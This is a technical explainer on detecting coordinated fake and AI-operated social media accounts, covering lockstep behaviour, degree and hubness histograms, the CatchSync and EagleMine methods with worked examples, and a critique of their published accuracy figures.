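# Detecting AI-operated accounts as small clusters in account-feature histograms

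## Lockstep groups, micro-clusters and AI-operated accounts

Lockstep detection looks for fraudulent accounts on a large network by finding groups that behave too much alike. A single fake account can be hard to tell from a quiet or eccentric real one, but ten thousand fake accounts under one operator are easier to spot because they tend to follow the same people, repost the same messages or act in the same hours. Accounts show lockstep behaviour when several of them act on the same targets, or at the same times, far more often than independent users would. Jiang, Cui and Beutel, who studied this behaviour on the Chinese service Tencent Weibo, describe groups that consistently follow the same accounts, "often with little other activity".

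Researchers developed these methods mainly against sellers of fake followers, likes and reviews, whose accounts ran on simple scripts. Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to instructions, can now run accounts too, without having to repeat themselves as scripts do. It is an open question whether groups of these accounts are still similar enough to detect, and the answer depends on what the detectors measure.

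### Networks as graphs

The methods treat a social network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. On Twitter (now X), each account is a node and each follow is a directed link from the follower to the account followed, which need not follow back. For *What is Twitter, a Social Network or a News Media?*, Kwak, Lee and colleagues (2010) collected 41.7 million profiles and 1.47 billion follow links in the summer of 2009. Of the pairs of users with any link between them, 77.9% were linked in only one direction.

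A graph can also be two-sided, linking users to the things they act on, such as reviewers to products or visitors to websites. In *Beyond outliers and on to micro-clusters*, Feng, Liu and colleagues use a two-sided graph from the microblog Sina Weibo, in which 50.1 million reposts connect 2.75 million users to 8.08 million messages. Two-sided graphs are useful because accounts under one operator are often connected only through their common targets.

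A node's degree is its number of links. In-degree counts the links an account receives, such as followers, and out-degree counts the links it sends, such as accounts followed. Both vary enormously. Myers, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Information Network or Social Network?*, used Twitter's complete graph from the second half of 2012, with 175 million active users. The median user had 16 followers, and 95% had no more than 339, but the most-followed account had 14.7 million. For accounts followed, the median was 39 and the maximum was 757,000. Such distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that most values are small but a few are so large that the average describes few accounts well.

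One common model of a heavy tail is the power law, in which the share of accounts with degree *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α) for some constant α. It appears as a downward-sloping straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Myers and colleagues found that a power law fitted follower counts best, while a log-normal curve (where the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve) fitted the number of accounts followed. For fraud detection, the choice of curve matters less than its smoothness. If people decide independently whom to follow, about as many should follow 20 accounts as follow 19 or 21, so a jump at one exact number needs an explanation.

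### Feature histograms and micro-clusters

A feature is any number that a detector can compute for every account, such as out-degree or posts per day. A feature histogram divides the range of one or more features into bins and counts the accounts in each. With two features, the bins form a grid, and colouring each bin by its count turns the grid into a heatmap.

Heavy-tailed features such as follower counts need bins that widen as the values grow. If every bin were 1,000 followers wide, more than 95% of users in the 2012 figures would fall in the first bin, and reaching the top account would take about 14,700 more bins. Bins that double in width (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on) cover the same range with only 24 bins and spread ordinary users over many of them.

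If 5,000 fake accounts each follow about 700 paying customers and nobody else, out-degree alone puts them in the bin from 512 to 1,023, along with many enthusiastic real users. A second feature, such as hubness, can separate the two groups. An account has high hubness when it follows accounts that many other high-hubness accounts also follow. Real users who follow 700 accounts usually include some celebrities and score high, while the fakes follow only obscure customers and score low. In a histogram of both features, all 5,000 fakes fall into a few neighbouring bins that contain hardly any other accounts.

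A micro-cluster is a small, dense group of accounts that lies apart from the majority in a feature histogram. Feng and colleagues built a program, EagleMine, that searches heatmaps for such groups. Every large network has many individual outliers, but thousands of accounts that are unusual in the same way are harder to explain by chance.

### Why bought accounts move together

*Follow the Green* (Stringhini, Wang and colleagues, 2013) compared 13 prominent services that sell followers and found prices of $40 to $216 per 10,000 followers, or 0.4 to 2.2 cents each. A seller can hardly afford to build and maintain an account for a single sale at that price, so the same account has to serve many customers.

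Some sellers create fake accounts in bulk, while others run what Stringhini and colleagues call a pyramid scheme, in which real users hand over control of their accounts in return for a few free followers. The seller then makes those accounts follow one another and the paying customers. These accounts are harder for a platform to deal with than fake ones, because suspending them also punishes their owners.

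Shah, Lamba and colleagues (2017), in *The Many Faces of Link Fraud*, tested how much services that sell followers reuse the same accounts. They created two empty Twitter accounts for each of eight services and ordered 1,000 followers for each account. The accounts had no followers beforehand, so any that arrived were almost certainly bought. The overlap between two deliveries is the number of followers they share divided by the size of the smaller delivery. Two services sent nearly the same followers to both of their test accounts, with overlaps of 0.996 and 0.953. The overlap was only 0.024 at two others, Devumi and Twitterboost.

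Even a small overlap between two deliveries can be used to estimate the size of the stock. If both deliveries are random draws from one pool, the pool's size is roughly the product of the two delivery sizes divided by the number of accounts in common. Devumi delivered 1,360 and 1,354 followers, of which 1,358 and 1,354 remained. The remaining sets shared 33 accounts, which gives a pool of about 55,700. The true stock may have been far larger. The Irish Times' *US company sells over 200 million twitter followers* recounts a New York Times investigation that put the stock at 3.5 million automated accounts or more and the total delivered at over 200 million followers, or some 57 sales per account. Either the test orders drew on a small part of the stock, or the stock had grown by the time of the investigation.

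When a service reuses the same accounts for many customers, those accounts end up following many of the same people. The Devumi accounts that Shah and colleagues examined followed about 930 others on average. Together, they had 1.4% of the possible links to everyone that any of them followed. The share was 0.2 to 0.3% at the four services that drew on real users' accounts, because real users also have friends and interests of their own. The followers from the fake-account services rarely followed one another and were connected mainly through the customers they shared.

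In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) speculate about why accounts under one operator act at about the same time. They suggest that the operator runs many accounts from a few machines for a limited period because machines and labour cost money. They also suggest that customers set deadlines, typically for a certain number of likes or friends within a certain number of days.

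Activity logs from Facebook and Instagram fit that description. One group of 450 Facebook accounts spent a week posting spam photos for diet pills from a few internet addresses. On Instagram, a sample of 1,000 accounts from a campaign of about 7,000 followed the same users in bursts, and the whole group was inactive between bursts. Equal-sized samples of normal users did not show this pattern.

### Three million accounts that followed exactly 20 others

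The best-known example of lockstep following comes from *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks*, in which Jiang, Cui and colleagues present a detector called CatchSync. In a Twitter graph of 41.7 million accounts, they found 3 million that each followed exactly 20 users, all from the same set. This group was large enough to create a sharp spike at 20 in the out-degree distribution of the entire network. Some of the names looked machine-made, such as @Buy_AB22 and @Buy_BT27. Removing every account that CatchSync flagged made the distribution much smoother.

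Jiang and colleagues write that suspicious followers "presumably" caused the spikes, but the one at 20 has a more ordinary explanation. Kwak and colleagues had already noticed the same irregularity and traced it to Twitter's sign-up page, which offered each newcomer 20 people to follow with a single click. The graph used by Jiang and colleagues has the same numbers of accounts and links as Kwak's. *CatchSync*, the first paper on the method, by Jiang, Cui and colleagues, dates that graph to July 2009.

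Twitter's own posts support them. *Suggested Users* (2009) dates the start of the suggestions to early that year, a few months before the data collection. *Power Suggestions*, posted when Twitter later replaced the feature, describes the old practice as suggesting "a random set of 20 users". The blogger Anil Dash was on the list, and his *Life on the List* (2009) explains that the 20 came from a pool of more than 400. The 3 million accounts each followed exactly 20 users from one set, as a newcomer would after accepting the suggestions and then losing interest.

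Some arithmetic also supports this. Three million accounts with 20 follows each make 60 million links, or an average of 150,000 new followers for each of 400 suggested users. Kwak and colleagues found more accounts above 100,000 followers than a power law predicts, although celebrities alone might explain the excess.

The evidence for fraud is the odd names and the smoother curve. The smoother curve is weak evidence, because removing 3 million accounts from a spike flattens it whoever they belong to. Jiang and colleagues also had volunteers read the profiles of 1,000 Twitter accounts, half of them drawn from all the accounts the program had flagged, not just this group. The volunteers judged only 173 suspicious. The researchers reply that people find group attacks hard to recognise one account at a time. Even so, most of the 3 million were probably real newcomers who had accepted a default,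 with some bought accounts among them.

Another group from the same study looks much more like purchased followers, and a one-click offer of 20 names cannot produce it. It consisted of 91,035 followers and 667 accounts that they followed. The three followers whose profiles the researchers show had posted almost nothing, followed about 700 accounts each and had about 400 followers each. The accounts they followed included a self-described search-engine marketer and an estate agent with 164,700 followers.

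A spike or dense bin is evidence of a common cause, but that cause may be the platform itself. Myers and colleagues report another spike at 2,000 accounts followed, which exactly matches a limit that Twitter imposed on users with few followers.

### AI-operated accounts

The accounts in these examples were, as far as anyone knows, run by people or scripts. A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance, and these rules produce regularities that a detector can count. *The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019) lists a bot that checked a Twitter account every 20 seconds and a network of bots whose tweets all came from Windows Phone.

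An AI-operated account is one whose posts and actions are chosen mainly by an LLM, with or without a human operator. The model receives instructions and some context, perhaps a description of a character and the latest posts in a discussion, and generates a response to that situation. Its output can differ each time even when the instructions do not. Four things that a simple script holds fixed can therefore vary from one account to the next:

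- the text, since a thousand posts can make one point without having a sentence in common;
- the persona, meaning the biography, interests and tone that an account presents;
- the timing, because the model can react to events where a script would keep to a timetable;
- the choice of action, whether to post, reply, repost, follow or do nothing.

This freedom is behind warnings about AI "swarms", large coordinated groups of such accounts. But accounts that share a model and a set of instructions may be rather alike in practice, and their similarity needs to be measured.

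The word "mainly" in the definition excludes a common hybrid, in which an LLM writes the posts while a script decides when to publish them and whom to follow. The text of such an account may vary, but its links and timing are as regular as any other script's. The definition also doesn't depend on motive. A service that openly uses an LLM to summarise the news can be AI-operated and harmless, while people paid to like the same page are harmful but not AI-operated. If a customer orders 5,000 accounts to promote the same 50 products, the accounts will have those products in common even if an LLM words each post differently.

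### Four assumptions behind the methods

Group detection rests on four assumptions, which from here on have fixed names.

*Shared task* is the assumption that members of an operation serve the same targets, such as customers to follow, messages to repost or products to rate. Jiang and colleagues give this economic premise as the reason suspicious accounts behave alike.

*Similarity* means the members look alike in the features the detector measures. Accounts that share a task are not necessarily similar. Two accounts can promote the same product but differ in age, activity and number of links, and a histogram of those features would put them in different bins.

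*Rarity* means that the members look unlike most accounts. Without rarity, even a tightly packed group is hidden in the crowded part of the histogram. EagleMine, for example, treats the largest group of accounts as normal and scores the others by how far they depart from it.

The *diverse majority* assumption is that ordinary users do not look alike and so seldom form small, dense groups. Cao and colleagues rely on it when they treat any sufficiently large cluster of accounts with matching actions as malicious.

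The detector misses real operations if similarity or rarity fails, and it flags innocent people if diverse majority fails. If shared task fails, there is no reason to look for groups. The following sections test each of the four, first on older kinds of fraud and then on AI-operated accounts.

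## Choosing which account features to plot

A lockstep group is separate from the majority in a histogram only if it differs from them on the plotted features. The detector's designer has to choose which links to count and what to compute from them, and a better clustering method cannot make up for a poor choice.

### Which links to count

A platform records many kinds of link, and each gives a different graph. Jiang and colleagues list who follows whom on Twitter, who likes which page on Facebook and who rates which product on Amazon. They also include web traffic, because hijacked computers that flood a website with requests form the same pattern as fake followers around the account that bought them.

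The natural choice is the link that the customer pays for, such as a follow. *Detecting Suspicious Following Behavior in Multimillion-Node Social Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) proposes studying what fake followers must do to earn money rather than how they look. An operator who sells follows can stop posting duplicate tweets or malicious web addresses but must still deliver the follows, even if an LLM runs the accounts.

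Another option is to link accounts to the resources they use. According to *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018), fraudsters try to use few phone numbers and internet addresses and little time, so their accounts form unusually dense groups. If 500 accounts share five internet addresses, a graph linking accounts to addresses groups them together even when they promote unrelated products. However, usually only the platform has this data, and innocent people on the same campus or mobile network also share addresses.

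### Pairs of features

*EagleMine* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) recommends features that are fast to compute and follow a pattern across most accounts, so that exceptions stand out. Candidates include degree, PageRank (Google's original measure of a web page's importance) and timing features. A single feature rarely isolates a group, so detectors usually plot two features that normally rise together and look for accounts where they don't.

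Plotting *out-degree against hubness*, as in the earlier example of 5,000 fakes, reveals accounts that follow many people but hardly anyone important. Fake followers often have similar out-degrees because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, a seller can easily set every account to follow the same number of customers.

Plotting *in-degree against authority* exposes accounts that buy followers. An account has high authority when many high-hubness accounts follow it. Someone who buys 50,000 followers gets the in-degree of a minor celebrity but not the authority. On Tencent Weibo, Jiang and colleagues found a micro-cluster of these buyers. They had between 1,000 and 100,000 followers each, and less authority than other accounts with similar follower counts.

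Plotting *triangles against degree*, the number of friends an account has, exposes odd friendship patterns. A triangle is a set of three accounts that are all linked to one another. An account with 50 friends can belong to at most 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 triangles, which happens only if all its friends are friends with each other. Feng and colleagues plot these two features for friendships on the social network Tagged. Accounts with too many triangles for their degree belong to a near-clique, such as a ring of fakes that befriend one another. An account with too few is at the centre of a star, like a spammer who has befriended thousands of strangers.

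Triangle counts are useless on a two-sided graph, where users link only to items and so never form triangles. They would also miss most of the fake followers that Shah and colleagues bought, since those accounts rarely followed one another.

### Computing hubness

Hubness and authority come from HITS, a method for ranking web pages that Jon Kleinberg published in 1999. An account's authority is the sum of its followers' hubness, and its hubness is the sum of the authority of the accounts it follows. Because each score depends on the other, the computer starts with every hubness at 1 and applies the two rules in turn until the ratios between the scores stop changing.

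In this example, six followers each follow two accounts. A, B and C follow the celebrities X and Y. D follows X and a shop, K, that has bought followers. The fakes F and G follow K and L, which has also bought followers. In the first round, an account's authority is its number of followers: 4 for X, 3 for Y, 3 for K and 2 for L. A's hubness is then 4 + 3 = 7 and F's is 3 + 2 = 5. The table gives hubness after each round, scaled so that A's is always 1.

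| Followers | Follow | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | X and Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | X and K | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| F, G | K and L | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

All six have an out-degree of 2, but the fakes end with about a quarter of A's hubness. Authority separates the targets in the same way. Y and K each have three followers, but K's final authority is 43% of Y's.

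Let the matrix entry in row *i* and column *j* be 1 if account *i* follows account *j*, and 0 otherwise. Hubness is the first left singular vector of this matrix, and authority is the first right singular vector. Standard software can compute both even for very large networks, and each round of the computation takes time proportional to the number of links.

Fakes can also score high. If the example had ten fakes instead of two, K and L would become the main authorities, and each fake would have about 27 times A's hubness. A detector should therefore look for groups that score far above or below the majority.

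### Bins and dimensions

Hubness and authority are as unevenly distributed as follower counts, so they also need bins that grow in proportion to the values. Jiang and colleagues place their grid lines at powers of 2 on both axes, going up from 1 for degree and down from 1 (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on) for the HITS scores. On this grid, 20 and 40 followers are as far apart as 20,000 and 40,000. That seems right, since 20 extra followers are a much bigger change for a small account than for a large one.

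Bins that are too wide mix fakes with real users, and bins that are too narrow split up a group. Jiang and colleagues tried grids from 1,000 by 1,000 cells down to 10 by 10. Accuracy held up on grids larger than 50 by 50 but fell sharply at 20 by 20. Their default of 40 by 80 did as well as the finest grid. Any fixed grid also has arbitrary edges, so customers with 1,020 and 1,030 followers land in different bins when an edge falls at 1,024.

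Each added feature multiplies the number of cells in the histogram. With 24 bins per feature, two features make 576 cells, five make about 8 million and six make 191 million. The 41.7 million accounts in the 2009 Twitter data would average 72,000 per cell with two features, five per cell with five features, and one for every five cells with six. When most cells are nearly empty, a dense spot is hard to define. Feng and colleagues suggest at most five dimensions for this reason, and because the shapes of distributions become hard to handle in higher dimensions. A person checking the output by eye will probably want two.

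### CatchSync: comparing an account's targets

An operator can easily change a fake account's own features, for example by having it follow a few hundred more people. Jiang and colleagues therefore designed CatchSync to examine the accounts it follows, called its targets. The program builds a histogram of all targets by in-degree and authority, then checks where each follower's targets fall. An ordinary user's targets range from celebrities to school friends and are scattered across the histogram. A fake account's targets are customers of a follower seller, and they tend to fall close together.

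CatchSync assumes similarity among the accounts' targets rather than among the accounts themselves, so it can catch fakes that differ in age, activity and writing style if their customers are alike. That makes it an interesting candidate for detecting AI-operated accounts, although the method dates from 2014 and its real-world test data from 2009 and 2011, long before LLMs could run accounts.

The closeness *c*(*v*, *w*) of two accounts *v* and *w* is 1 if they fall in the same grid cell and 0 otherwise. Suppose account *u* has *d* targets and the network has *N* accounts.

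- Synchronicity is the average closeness over all pairs of *u*'s targets: sync(*u*) = (1/*d*²) Σ *c*(*v*, *v*′), where *v* and *v*′ each run over the targets.
- Normality is the average closeness between *u*'s targets and all accounts: norm(*u*) = (1/(*dN*)) Σ *c*(*v*, *w*), where *v* runs over the targets and *w* over the whole network.

If an account has 20 targets in one cell, every pair of targets is close and its synchronicity is 1. If that cell holds 1% of all accounts, its normality is 0.01. If the 20 targets fall in 20 different cells, each target is close only to itself, so 20 of the 400 pairs are close and synchronicity is 20/400 = 0.05.

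The program can compute synchronicity and normality from the share of accounts in each cell, without comparing accounts pair by pair. Let *f*_g be the share of *u*'s targets in cell *g* and *b*_g the share of all accounts there. Synchronicity is the sum of *f*_g² over all cells, and normality is the sum of *f*_g*b*_g. Jiang and colleagues report that computing both measures takes about a tenth as long as computing the degrees and HITS scores.

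CatchSync scores each account separately and doesn't check whether flagged accounts follow any of the same accounts. Someone who follows only small local bands, all with a few thousand fans and little authority, could score as high as a bought follower. A bought follower whose customers are of very different sizes could go undetected, even if a thousand other accounts follow exactly the same customers.

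### The lowest possible synchronicity

High synchronicity alone is not suspicious. A person who follows 20 friends, each with a few dozen followers, may have all 20 targets in the most crowded cell of the grid. The account's synchronicity is then 1, but its normality is also high, because most people on the network resemble those friends. Jiang and colleagues therefore needed the lowest synchronicity possible at a given normality as a baseline.

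Let *M* be the number of occupied cells, *n* the given normality and *s* the background's own synchronicity, which is the sum of *b*_g² over all cells. The task is to choose the shares *f*_g so that the sum of *f*_g² is as small as possible, subject to two conditions: the shares must add up to 1, and the sum of *f*_g*b*_g must equal *n*. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles such problems by adding each condition to the quantity to be minimised, multiplied by an unknown constant:

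Σ *f*_g² + λ(Σ *f*_g − 1) + μ(Σ *f*_g*b*_g − *n*)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every *f*_g is zero, so for each cell

2*f*_g + λ + μ*b*_g = 0.

Three sums over the cells turn this into equations without the individual shares:

- adding the equation up over all cells gives 2 + *M*λ + μ = 0;
- multiplying it by *b*_g before adding gives 2*n* + λ + μ*s* = 0;
- multiplying it by *f*_g before adding gives 2*s*_min + λ + μ*n* = 0, where *s*_min is the synchronicity sought.

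The equations without *s*_min give λ = 2(*s* − *n*)/(1 − *Ms*) and μ = −2 − *M*λ. Putting these into the remaining equation gives

*s*_min(*n*) = (−*Mn*² + 2*n* − *s*) / (1 − *Ms*).

This is a minimum and not a maximum, because a sum of squares curves upward in every direction. The formula is easier to read in the equivalent form

*s*_min(*n*) = 1/*M* + (*n* − 1/*M*)² / (*s* − 1/*M*).

It describes a parabola whose lowest point is 1/*M*, the synchronicity of an account with its targets spread evenly over all occupied cells. When *n* equals *s*, the minimum is *s* itself, which is what an account gets if its targets are a perfect miniature of the whole network. (If the background itself were perfectly even, *s* would equal 1/*M* and the formula would break down, but real networks are nowhere near that.)

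For a grid with 100 occupied cells and a background synchronicity of 0.1, three accounts with 20 targets each compare as follows.

| Where the targets fall | Synchronicity | Normality | Lowest possible synchronicity | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell with 1% of all accounts | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 20 cells with 3% each on average | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| One cell with 30% of all accounts | 1 | 0.30 | 0.944 | 0.056 |

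The person in the last row, who follows only ordinary friends, has the same synchronicity as the bought follower in the top row but almost none of the excess.

The derivation allows negative shares, which no real account can have, so the true minimum is sometimes higher than the curve but never lower. The two main papers also count cells differently, which matters in code. The 2014 proof uses *M* cells, which can be fewer than the whole grid, while the 2016 journal version uses all the cells. Empty cells cannot contain targets, so counting them only loosens the bound. In the last row of the table, counting all 3,200 cells of the default grid would raise the excess from 0.056 to 0.099.

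### Flagging the outliers

CatchSync subtracts *s*_min from each account's synchronicity and flags the account if this excess is more than three standard deviations above the average. Jiang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 5 standard deviations on artificial networks. Precision (the share of flagged accounts that were fake) and recall (the share of fakes that the program flagged) both stayed above 0.8. They call the method parameter-free, which is slightly overstated because the threshold and the grid are both choices. The defaults seem safe, though.

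If the excess followed a bell curve, which it may not, about one account in 740 would exceed the threshold by chance. In any distribution, at most a tenth of the values can lie more than three standard deviations above the average (Cantelli's inequality), so CatchSync can never flag more than 10% of a network. In the simplest case, where all fakes have the same high excess and all other accounts have none, CatchSync flags every fake as long as fakes make up less than a tenth of all accounts, and flags nobody once they reach a tenth.

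Accounts with very few links cause a related problem. An account with one target always has a synchronicity of 1, because its only pair is the target with itself. If that target is a celebrity in a sparse cell, the account looks as suspicious as a bought follower. A few such new accounts would be false alarms, and millions of them would raise the threshold for all accounts. A builder can avoid both problems by scoring only accounts with, say, at least 20 links.

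The program can also flag targets as likely buyers of followers. In the 2014 version, a target's score is the proportion of its followers that the program flagged. By that measure, the celebrities whom Twitter suggested to newcomers in 2009 might well look as if they had bought followers.

### Tests on artificial networks

Jiang and colleagues generated networks of 1, 2 and 3 million accounts with power-law degrees and added five groups of fake followers to each. The smallest group had 1,000 followers, because that was often the smallest package on sale, and each follower linked to 20 of 100 customers. Each group was twice the size of the one before, so the largest had 16,000 followers and 1,600 customers. CatchSync's reported accuracy was 0.998, 0.987 and 0.956 on the three networks. The best of three rivals was OddBall, which looks for near-cliques and stars, with 0.827, 0.796 and 0.755.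 When half of each fake's links went to random ordinary accounts as camouflage, CatchSync's accuracy on the largest network fell to 0.764.

Accuracy normally means the share of all accounts that a detector classifies correctly, but these figures are hard to reconcile with that definition. Only 31,000 of the 3 million accounts were fake followers, so a program that flagged nobody would score 0.990. Under that definition, an accuracy of 0.956 would mean more than 100,000 false alarms, which is inconsistent with a precision above 0.8 on the same networks. The researchers presumably computed accuracy differently, perhaps on a smaller sample.

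### Tests on Twitter and Tencent Weibo

The real data were far larger. Jiang and colleagues used the 2009 Twitter graph and two snapshots of Tencent Weibo. The January 2011 snapshot had 117 million accounts and 3.1 billion links. By that November, the network had grown to 354 million accounts and 12.2 billion links.

Five student volunteers labelled the 1,000 Twitter profiles and, in the same way, 1,000 Weibo accounts, half of which CatchSync had flagged. They looked for closed accounts, machine-made names, hundreds of follows with hardly any posts, and repetitive or malicious content. An account counted as suspicious if at least three of the five students thought it was. This gave 237 suspicious accounts on Weibo and 173 on Twitter.

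The researchers compared CatchSync with OutRank, which finds outliers by simulating random walks over a similarity graph, and SPOT, which learns from the words and malicious links in an account's tweets. They also tested a combination that flags an account if either CatchSync or SPOT does.

| Reported accuracy on | SPOT | OutRank | CatchSync | CatchSync with SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2009 | 0.597 | 0.412 | 0.751 | 0.813 |
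| Weibo, January 2011 | 0.653 | 0.377 | 0.694 | 0.785 |
| Weibo, November 2011 | 0.611 | 0.336 | 0.654 | 0.709 |

CatchSync alone was more accurate than SPOT by 26% on Twitter and by only 6 to 7% on Weibo. CatchSync and SPOT combined were more accurate than SPOT alone by 36% on Twitter and 20% on Weibo. In the summaries of both main papers, these larger gains appear as CatchSync's.

CatchSync's reported accuracy on the Twitter accounts, 0.751, is higher than the counts allow. It flagged 500 of the 1,000 accounts, and the students found 173 of the 1,000 suspicious. Even if CatchSync flagged all 173, the other 327 flagged accounts would be errors, so its accuracy could be at most 0.673. A program that flagged nobody would score 0.827, more than any method in the Twitter row. The order of the methods may be right, but the figures are not a sound basis for predicting how a new detector will perform.

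The students found at most 35% of the flagged accounts suspicious in the Twitter sample and 47% in the Weibo sample, so precision measured against their labels can be no higher than that. Some of the other flagged accounts are surely fakes that look normal when viewed one profile at a time, but there is no way to tell from the labels how many.

*Detecting Suspicious Following Behavior in Multimillion-Node Social Networks* describes a different check. The researchers collected accounts whose names fit a narrow pattern, such as "Buy_" followed by two letters and two digits on Twitter, and whose owners gave 1 January as their birthday. Without access to names or birthdays, CatchSync flagged 99.2% of the 7,738 such accounts on Twitter and 96.7% of the 10,787 on Weibo. The best competing method found 67.4% and 75.2%. This is good evidence that CatchSync catches scripted accounts. However, the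 check does not measure false alarms, and accounts whose creator did not vary their names are probably among the easiest to catch.

The remaining evidence is the shape of the out-degree distribution. Removing the flagged accounts smoothed the curves for both Weibo graphs, as it had for Twitter, and left all three close to a power law. Jiang and colleagues call this strong evidence of high recall, because CatchSync does not use that distribution directly. But a smoother curve does not prove that the removed accounts were fake, and a power law is a doubtful standard for out-degree, since Myers and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution fit it on Twitter.

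### Known weaknesses

CatchSync misses accounts with too few follow connections to score. Jiang and colleagues found that many of the suspicious accounts it missed had few followers and followed few people, but posted many links to online games and shops. SPOT could often catch these accounts from their text, which explains why combining the two methods worked best. An LLM that rewrites every post would presumably weaken SPOT first.

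Latah also reports that CatchSync performs poorly as attacks become denser and is effective only on isolated dense blocks. The survey cites *Actionable Objective Optimization for Suspicious Behavior Detection on Large Bipartite Graphs* (2018) for this and explains that synchronicity becomes less significant. The effect of density is not obvious from the formula, since extra links between the same fakes and customers leave the customers as alike as before. The need for isolation is clearer, because if the customers also have many real followers, their authority rises towards what is normal for their size and they scatter among ordinary accounts in the grid.

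The 2018 paper calls false positives a serious issue for detectors that score accounts by the density of their links, and argues that platforms cannot automatically suspend users based on such scores. It proposes a method for making decisions about the accounts that receive links, such as sellers and people with followers.

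## Finding and scoring micro-clusters in the histogram

CatchSync uses its histogram to score individual accounts, whereas EagleMine searches the histogram for groups, describes the shape of each one and scores it. Feng and colleagues modelled EagleMine on the way people read a heatmap, first noticing connected patches of colour and then the smaller, denser patches inside them. They published it in a 2017 preprint, a 2019 conference paper and a 2021 journal paper, and the three versions differ in ways that affect the implementation.

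### Flooding the histogram

EagleMine treats the histogram as a landscape, where each bin's height is the number of accounts in it, and raises the water level in steps. At each level, adjacent bins that are still above water form islands. Two peaks with a low ridge between them start as one island and become two when the water covers the ridge.

Because bin counts are heavy-tailed, the level rises by equal steps in the logarithm of the count, with a default step of 0.2. With base-2 logarithms, each step raises the level by about 15%, and 50 steps take it from one account per bin to about 1,000. After each step, the program smooths the islands with an image-processing operation called binary opening. This keeps only the parts of an island that can hold a two-by-two square of bins, so it removes isolated bins and bridges one bin wide.

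The program records the islands in a tree whose root contains all occupied bins. Each island's parent is the larger island that contained it at the previous level.

### A worked example

This small histogram has two rows of out-degree and ten columns of hubness, and each number is a count of accounts.

| Hubness column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
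| Higher out-degree | 60 | 190 | 200 | 50 | 6 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower out-degree | 60 | 190 | 200 | 50 | 6 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Columns 1 to 4 contain the main group of 1,000 accounts. Column 5 is nearly empty, columns 6 and 7 contain a second group of 180, and columns 9 and 10 contain a third group of 20. As the water rises, the islands change as follows.

| Accounts needed per bin | Islands above water |
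|---|---|
| 1 to 4.6 | Columns 1–7 (1,192 accounts) and columns 9–10 (20) |
| 5.3 | Columns 1–7 (1,192) |
| 6.1 to 37 | Columns 1–4 (1,000) and columns 6–7 (180) |
| 42 to 169 | Main group only, shrinking from 1,000 accounts to 780 |
| 194 | None, because the smoothing removes the one column still above water |

The 180 accounts separate from the main group at a density threshold of 6.1, but by then the group of 20 has already fallen below the threshold. No single threshold in this table shows all three groups separately.

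DBSCAN, a widely used clustering algorithm, has this problem. It treats a point as part of a dense area if a minimum number of points lie within a given distance of it, and joins neighbouring dense areas into clusters. Feng and colleagues ran it with a distance of one bin, so each bin's count includes the bins directly beside, above and below it. On the grid above, the minimum would have to be more than 112 to separate the 180 accounts from the main group, but no more than 15 to keep the group of 20. EagleMine's tree contains the islands from every level, so the final selection can include groups of very different density.

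### Tidying the tree

Most steps shrink the islands only a little, which produces long chains in the tree. The program contracts these chains by removing every island that has exactly one child and linking that child to the removed island's parent. In the example, this leaves the root, the island of columns 1–7 and the tops of the three groups.

Pruning removes small bumps on top of an island, where neighbouring bins differ by chance. Under the 2021 rule, the program deletes an island's children if together they contain no more than 95% of its accounts. In the example, the children of columns 1–7 contain 1,000 + 180 = 1,180 of the island's 1,192 accounts at the split, or 99%, so they stay. But the published pseudocode contracts the tree first, which reduces the main group to its top. The children then contain only 780 + 180 = 960 accounts, or 81%, and pruning would delete the micro-cluster.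 A builder should therefore use the islands' sizes at the split, and should apply the 95% limit to the children's combined total. Applying it to each child separately would delete every micro-cluster that splits off from the majority, since a micro-cluster holds far less than 95% of the island they shared.

The earlier papers give different rules. In the 2017 preprint, Feng and colleagues prune the children if their total area is less than half of the parent's. The 2019 paper by Feng and colleagues uses the same 95% threshold as the 2021 paper but reverses the condition, so that the program prunes children with "no less than 95%" of the parent's accounts. The 2021 wording makes more sense, because the 2019 rule, taken literally, would delete the children after a clean split between a large group and a micro-cluster, which is the kind of split the program is supposed to find.

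Finally, the program expands each island by adding rings of occupied bins around it, until it touches another island or has doubled its number of bins. Without this expansion, the next step would include only the peak of each group. In the example, contraction leaves only columns 2 and 3 of the main group, and expansion restores columns 1 and 4. Expansion may also add the 12 accounts in column 5 to the island of 180.

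### Selecting the groups

The tree contains many overlapping candidates, and EagleMine chooses among them by working down from the root. It fits a statistical distribution to each island it reaches and tests the fit. If the test rejects the fit, the program moves on to the island's children. Otherwise it keeps the island as one group and ignores everything below it.

The program models most islands with a normal (Gaussian) distribution that has one dimension per feature. It cuts the distribution off at the edge of the histogram, because many accounts have the lowest possible values and pile up there. A bin's probability is the volume under this truncated curve over the bin. For the largest island at each level, the program uses a mixture of such curves, because the majority of accounts usually forms a triangle rather than an ellipse. It chooses the parameters by maximum likelihood, which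 means picking the values that make the observed data most probable.

EagleMine checks the fit with an Anderson-Darling test, which compares the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve, giving extra weight to the tails. At the 1% significance level, the test wrongly rejects a correct curve about once in 100 tests. EagleMine projects the island onto each axis and rejects the fit if any projection fails.

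The test uses only which bins are occupied and disregards how many accounts they contain. Feng and colleagues tried tests and other criteria based on the counts, but the extreme heights of some bins made the results unstable. Testing the outline works if a narrow neck joins two groups, since the combined shape is nothing like an ellipse. But if a broad, thin layer of ordinary accounts fills the space between them, the outline may pass as a single group, and the micro-cluster disappears into its neighbour. In the worked example, the outline of columns 1–7 is a plain rectangle with no trace of the dip at column 5. (Fourteen bins are too few for a serious test anyway.)

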